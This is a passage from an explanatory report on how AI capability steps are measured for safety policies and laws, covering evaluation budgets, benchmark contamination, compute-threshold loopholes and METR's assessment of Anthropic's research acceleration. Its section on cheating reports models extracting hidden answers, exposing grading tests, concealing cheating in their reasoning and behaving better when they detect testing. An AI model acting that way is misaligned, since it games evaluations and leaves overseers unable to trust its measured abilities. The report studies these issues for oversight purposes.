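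A model that runs out of tokens on a task might still have failed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task, five independent attempts raise the chance to 67%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller. The gain also depends on whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. The 25.2-point gain is a fair guide to hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a poor guide to medicine, where a patient given several diagnoses may not know which is right. On HealthBench,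 models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A developer can remove part of the problem by testing the old and new models with the same token budget, but it still has to choose the budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the gap between generations widens as the budget grows. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the time horizon on its hacking tasks grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A typical step of one doubling at the smaller budget would therefore be about 1.6 doublings at the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets instead of only one. For a safety plan, the most relevant budget is the largest one a serious attacker could afford.

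### Cheating during the test

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work.

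METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Step from Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | −0.1 doublings |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 2.6 doublings |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Over 4.5 doublings |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing the wording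 could change the measured step.

AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. If testers miss more of the new model's cheating than the old model's, the step will look too large.

### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can stop measuring progress. Its 500 problems come from open-source software projects, and hidden tests check whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers filter out faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

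OpenAI investigated why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Its engineers examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had not requested. If those 82 problems could not be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which left the leading models almost no room to improve.

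GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the later release that added the setting. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Models that had seen the problems in training were also more likely to solve them. This contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers train on large amounts of public code. It can distort the measured step, since a newer model may have seen more copies and discussions of a public test than an older one. Zhu's economic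 study also found signs of contamination in several benchmarks.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Private tests offer better protection, but outsiders cannot easily check their quality. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the old benchmark as flawed and notes a major upgrade to its own scaffold in February 2026. Comparing scores from before and after the upgrade would mix its effect with those of contamination and real progress.

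### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead people without changing any result, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model's score typically varies by two points between runs. The best of ten runs will then score about three points above the average run. If the developer publishes the best of ten runs for its old model and a single run for its new one, the step will look about three points smaller, which helps the developer stay under a limit. Doing the reverse makes the step look larger, which helps in advertising. Choosing among benchmarks or scaffolds has the same effect.

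In an index that estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, one company's choices can also change another company's scores. In February 2026, a forecaster used an extended version of the ECI to predict time horizons for new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google then published many benchmark results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding them made one benchmark look easier and another harder, which changed the predictions substantially even though neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic model had changed.

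Outside testing reduces the developer's control but may not remove it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Aiming at a few influential tasks

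In late 2025, a critic of METR's chart pointed out that the best models' time horizons had risen that year from about one hour to four, a range that included only about 14 of METR's tasks. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, most of which were hacking contests or machine-learning work, so a developer could write or buy similar exercises and train its model on them. The critic did not accuse any company of doing this to influence the chart, but companies already train their models heavily on these skills for commercial reasons, which could have the same effect.

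The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, so 14 tasks spaced evenly across it would put seven in each doubling. By this rough estimate, each additional task that a model solved would lengthen its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling. Solving four more would add about 0.6 doublings, as much as the whole step from o3 to GPT-5 on those tasks.

A weakness in one kind of task can also lower the horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task that takes two to four hours. The critic thought most of those longer tasks were hacking contests, and suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons.

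Several people replied to the critic:

- A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, answered a further objection that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend. Other reasonable curves give the same trend.
- Another reader removed the very short tasks and repeated the analysis. Success still fell with task length at almost the same rate, although the correlation was much weaker.
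- Others noted that the chart covers six years and that researchers have found exponential trends in other data.

These replies defend the long-run trend well but give little support to the measurement of a single step, which may depend on a handful of tasks. METR's larger task set still has this problem, but at longer time horizons. Removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, and according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

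### When a model improves and its measure does not

A test score can also hide a real gain if the new model deliberately underperforms and the last fully tested one did not. METR reported in early 2026 that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, and warned that capable models may also limit their performance on other tests. METR uses automated monitors to look for deliberate underperformance. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to catch it, since models often do not mention cheating there.

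Input measures have a similar weakness because elicitation continues after training ends. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million in AISI's tests added 2.8 doublings without any more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 0.9 doublings for each fourfold increase in effective compute, so this gain corresponds to about three fourfold steps. The comparison is loose because their estimate comes from other tasks and a 50% success rate, but the gain is clearly large. It can also come long after the developer has tested the model because, as AISI notes, more people can afford large budgets as tokens become cheaper. A developer that tested its model only at today's usual budget could find a year later that the same model has exceeded its safety limit.

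### Getting around a compute limit

Heim and Koessler argued that compute limits are hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Developers can change their methods, though, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to do so. The paper is about fixed legal thresholds, but the same techniques can hide a scaling step.

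The simplest way to game a compute threshold is to split the step. Suppose a rule requires a full test after any fourfold increase in compute and compares each model with the one before. A developer could take two 3.9-fold steps and end with about 15 times its original compute without a full test. Comparing each model with the last fully tested one prevents this, as long as the developer cannot reset the baseline with a superficial test.

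A developer can also split a step less obviously, by fine-tuning an old model and treating the extra training as minor maintenance. Eleven rounds that each add 14% to the total would more than quadruple a model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They chose 15% because scaling laws imply that about 14.4% more compute reduces the loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they could distinguish from noise. This rule would still miss powerful methods that use little compute, such as one they mention that greatly improved some scores with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

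Distillation can also hide a step, because the compute count leaves out the larger model's training. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and they recommend that regulators account for reductions of up to tenfold. The main risk to a step limit is that a developer could distill an untested model, or another company's stronger model, and take a large step in capability while its own compute hardly grows. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe kickstarting, a related technique that lets the new model surpass its teacher.

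Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model and continues training it, saves 20% to 76% of the compute. At the upper end, a result that would normally take 8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.9 × 10^25. If the last fully tested model took 2 × 10^25, the compute count would show no step, although the new model is as good as one normally trained with four times the tested model's compute. Including the compute used to train the original smaller model would capture part of the difference.

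A developer can also move compute out of training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 99% of training compute. This is expensive for a service with millions of users, but much less so for someone solving one difficult problem. Shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning has a similar effect if the rule counts only the pre-training run. The European AI Act avoids part of this problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

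Hooker adds that the definition of training compute is loose enough for developers to manipulate the total. Some models have many specialized parts and use only a few for any given input, and the rules do not specify whether to count the compute for all of them. Some systems combine the answers of several separately trained models, so a developer might count one model or all of them. A company may also continue training a model that another company released, without knowing how much compute the original training used. A developer that changes its counting method between models can make the measured step much larger or smaller.

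Limits on effective compute cover some of these techniques, but they depend on an efficiency figure that outsiders usually can't verify. A developer whose methods have improved threefold could report no improvement and make a 12-fold step in effective compute look fourfold. A cloud company's records could confirm the compute, but the methods are secret. Even specialist testers rely on the developer for such information. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's own assertions about expected capabilities, training and elicitation. It also said it could not rule out a break in the trend caused by a breakthrough in methods or an especially large increase in compute.

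### Which measures resist which manipulation

A developer can defeat any measure by splitting a step into smaller ones, unless the measure uses the last fully tested model as its baseline. Other forms of manipulation affect some measures much more than others. In the approximate ratings below, "Weak" means that a developer could easily use that form of manipulation to change the measured step. Hiding a step from both compute records and test results would be harder, because distillation lowers only the compute count and poor elicitation lowers only the scores.

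| Measure | Changing the test conditions | Training on the tests | Publishing selected results | Distillation, or moving compute to later stages | False claims about efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | Strong | Strong | Strong, if outsiders can see the records | Weak | Strong |
| Effective compute, estimated from small trials | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, because the developer chooses the trials | Weak to moderate | Weak |
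| Benchmark average | Weak | Weak, if the tests are public | Moderate, because every model needs every score | Strong | Strong |
| Latent-ability index | Weak | Moderate, because one test is only a small part of the index | Weak, because models can have missing scores | Strong | Strong |
| Time horizon | Weak | Moderate, because most tasks are private but few are long | Strong, if an outside group runs the tests and can publish freely | Strong | Strong |
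| Private test of one dangerous ability | Weak | Strong, while the test stays secret | Weak, if the developer runs it | Strong | Strong |

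## Which measures company policies and laws use, and how one was tested in 2026

In their first safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to test their models each time effective compute grew by a fixed multiple. All three later dropped the multiples and now rely more on judgments about what a model can do. Lawmakers chose fixed levels of training compute, which are cruder but easier to check. Anthropic has also adopted a threshold based on the speed of progress, and METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 trying to measure that speed.

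### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The sixfold safety buffer had to cover whatever a model might gain between tests. A model that passed with exactly sixfold to spare could gain almost fourfold in effective compute before the next test. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, three months of post-training would multiply that by about 1.3, for a total of 5.3-fold, just inside the buffer.

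After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk area, its testers had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said it had no technique for predicting a buffer with confidence and had relied on past observations and rough predictions instead.

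Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so testers would not have to rush. At a rate of threefold a year, six months of post-training adds a factor of 1.7, and a model could gain 6.9-fold between tests, which is more than the old buffer would have covered.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold figure but used it differently. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of these conditions was enough:

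- The model did notably better on automated tests in risky areas, which Anthropic defined as a gain of at least fourfold in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.

A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order a full assessment. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

The rule compares each model with the last fully tested one, so Anthropic can't avoid full testing by splitting a large step into smaller ones. The first condition is about test performance, but its threshold is in units of compute, so Anthropic had to estimate the compute equivalent of a performance gain. The condition on fine-tuning uses calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for its effect.

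The two conditions were also separate, so a model with 3.5 times the effective compute of the last tested one, plus five months of fine-tuning, would have met neither. At a rate of threefold a year, five months of fine-tuning is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6, so the whole step would have been about 5.5-fold.

Version 2.2 also included a rough time horizon. Anthropic set an early checkpoint on the way to automated AI research, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. At that checkpoint, it aimed to have stronger protection against theft of the model and to begin testing for the more serious abilities, including the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

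In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgments than the company would like. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, already beyond the checkpoint's range.

### The rules since 2026

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new one built around Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of all its models together and the safeguards against them. The version with the latest triggers is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8. It has no fourfold rule. Anthropic must publish:

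- A Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports.
- A separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- A separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models.

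The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable". The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model comes into use, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

A fixed calendar allows larger steps when progress is faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, six months brings a threefold increase, or 0.8 fourfold steps. If it grows 81-fold a year, six months brings a ninefold increase, or 1.6 steps. The separate analyses are meant to cover these larger steps, but they depend on Anthropic judging that a model is significantly more capable.

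Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a review. The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and publish their opinion of its reasoning and redactions.

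### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) set tests at every doubling of effective compute, the shortest interval of the three companies. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set the longest, at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI would have reached six testing points, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

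| Company | When to test, in the first policy | When to assess, in a later policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: every twofold increase in effective compute | April 2025: before releasing a frontier model, and for agents or updates that bring a large enough gain in capability |
| Anthropic | September 2023: every fourfold increase, and every three months | July 2026: every three to six months, and for a significantly more capable model |
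| Google DeepMind | May 2024: every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: before the first outside release of a frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |

The later policies all depend on whether capability has risen by a lot, and none of them defines "a lot" with a number. This avoids having to estimate effective compute for models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. It also removes the main advantage of the old rules, which was that a developer, or an outsider who knew its training plan, could work out from the plan where the next test would fall.

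### Compute levels in law

The laws use levels of training compute rather than the size of the step from one model to the next. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model does not carry the special risks that the law presumes at that level. The Commission can also decide that a model below the level carries those risks, based on other evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users.

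| Law | Training compute | Extra duties for large companies | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None based on revenue | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

California's law counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. The law does not count the computation used to answer users.

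None of these laws limits the size of a step. Once a company trains all its leading models above the level, a new model with 10% more compute than the last has the same status as one with ten times as much. Some provisions do cover changes to existing models, though. California requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, without giving a number. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. That threshold is a 1.33-fold increase in total compute, or about 0.2 fourfold steps.

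The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to the companies' early policies. It asks developers of the riskiest models to run lighter tests at trigger points during development. Developers choose how far apart these points are and may define them by time, training compute, stage of development or other factors.

### A threshold for the speed of progress

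Version 3.4 also has a threshold for a change in the rate of progress. It concerns AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic worries could make every other danger arrive very quickly. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so in the case of "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

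- Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- Automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

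Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Growth compounds, so two such years multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81, and an 18-fold increase in one year would fall well short of doubling the rate. An ordinary year contains about 1.6 fourfold steps, and a year at double the rate contains about 3.2.

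In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That is much easier to reach, since researchers are only one of the inputs to progress.

The condition is about capabilities, an outcome, but the worked example multiplies inputs. They give the same answer only if every fourfold increase in effective compute raises capability by the same amount. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, each fourfold increase adds 5.5 points on the ECI, so a year of 9-fold growth adds 8.7 points and a year of 81-fold growth adds 17.4. If the second ninefold increase in the 81-fold year added only two-thirds as many points as the first, effective compute would have grown at twice the usual rate but capability at only 1.7 times its usual rate, and Anthropic would have to decide which figure counted.

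The size of the baseline matters too. Version 2.2 defined a similar threshold entirely in effective compute and set it at about 1,000-fold growth. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, 81-fold growth is only about 1.2 years of ordinary progress.

Anthropic's own index gives another baseline, on which its models gained 15.7 points a year before the 2026 speed-up. If a point on that index is about equal to an ECI point, Ho and colleagues' formula converts that gain into roughly 50-fold growth in effective compute a year, and twice the gain into about 2,500-fold growth. So "double the rate of progress" could mean 81-fold or 2,500-fold growth, depending on how Anthropic measures an ordinary year's progress.

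A rate on an index also depends on how the scale is spaced, which is disputed. A time horizon that doubled steadily every four months would meet the first condition several times a year if measured in minutes, but never if measured in doublings.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyze the data.

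METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have clear goals, and METR was uncertain how far the result applies to real work in general. Some press coverage left out this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

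The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models it has not released. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15. A five-point step therefore takes about two months instead of four.

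METR repeated the calculation with other reasonable choices of method and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

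Most of the remaining evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

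Those estimates of algorithmic progress matter particularly for this threshold. The AECI shows how fast scores rose, but separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute requires data on inputs, which outsiders cannot see. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. OpenAI did not allow METR to guarantee as much for GPT-5.6 Sol.

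Some features of the process slightly weaken the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions.

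### One jump or a steeper slope

A single large improvement can look like faster progress. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and twelve evenly spaced models come out over the next year. If the pace stays the same but one breakthrough adds six points to every model in the second half, a straight line through the year's scores has a slope of about 24 points, or 1.6 times the old rate. The following year would bring 15 points, but a forecaster who mistook the jump for a steeper slope would expect 24.

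Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time gain and the pace otherwise never changed. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI that builds its own better successors.) But Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores continue to climb at the faster rate. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's model reports, to 1.9.

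The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. dprkay found that the data fit a jump at Mythos combined with a steeper slope, which would then be about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old slope instead of 1.9 times. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone does not fit the data.

| Estimate | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic in April 2026, with the new trend starting at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
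| Anthropic in April 2026, with the new trend starting at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same, but with the slope changing ten weeks after the jump | 1.69 |

dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The unreleased and public models may be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the data contain fewer independent points than the graph shows, and the true uncertainty is larger.

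The measured rate also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining ones gained about 35 points a year since the change, while the Mythos line rose by 27 to 29. At those rates the smaller models would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one of the rates can't last. dprkay suggests that the smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the outputs of Mythos. Their fast rise would then come partly from this distillation, and should slow as they get close to Mythos.

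dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before during much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The error bars are wide enough, though, for all of this to be noise that happens to match what people expected. Most forecasters had in fact expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

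After a one-time jump, a developer that limits its steps needs to test the new model with unusual care and can then return to its old schedule. If the slope becomes steeper instead, every later model will be further from its predecessor unless the developer tests more often.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Meeting the threshold also depends on whether automating research caused the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, and everything else would have added about 0.2.

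METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of the speed-up in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic blacked out the details.

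After METR's report came out, a pseudonymous writer raised a more systematic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread. nostalgebraist argues that the best ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024 because progress sped up at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up only about a year later, and this change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any unreleased models. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. OpenAI's speed-up came before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused that speed-up, it may also have caused Anthropic's.

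This explanation would not meet the policy's condition about the cause, however steep the slope. It fits METR's finding that total training compute did not grow faster, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without raising the total. It fits less well with METR's view that AI explains why progress is still fast a year later. METR's reasons for that view are redacted, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment over a pattern they can check.

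The public arithmetic shows how much help from AI a doubling would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in stages. Anthropic's example can supply the numbers:

1. Effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. If training compute still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of ordinary gains in one. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times the usual speed.
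2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, and progress uses them up faster than before, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra guesses that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

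Cotra notes that this matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. The match is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty estimating their own speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

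### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private data to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

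Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in its conclusion, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. METR has the same concern about the benchmarks in the AECI, and saturation would tend to hide an acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in its November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

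The policy has no rule for an estimate of 1.9 with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could treat the threshold as crossed when the central estimate reaches two, when two falls inside the range, or only when the whole range lies above two. Under the second reading, the threshold was already crossed in November. Crossing it makes a model "highly capable", and outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report then becomes compulsory. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has committed to delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained.

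### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind applied a similar test to itself and reached the opposite result. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on that model, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research and development from end to end, and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment by the company.

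A score above the trend, such as Argon's, could be evidence that AI is speeding up research, but not if extra compute produced it. METR used the same reasoning at Anthropic when it ruled out faster growth in compute. METR made that judgment as an outsider with access to internal data, whereas Google itself made the judgment about Argon.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. Google's research may have sped up less than Anthropic's, and METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers together is what one would expect if Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals. But each company chose the tests for its own index, so the choice of tests could also explain why one index shows a steady line and the other a steeper one. Nobody has published scores for both companies' unreleased models on a single index.

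Google's account also changed within weeks. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released three more Gemini models between the Argon report and that interview. Either AI's contribution grew quickly in that time, or the index was too coarse to detect it in October.
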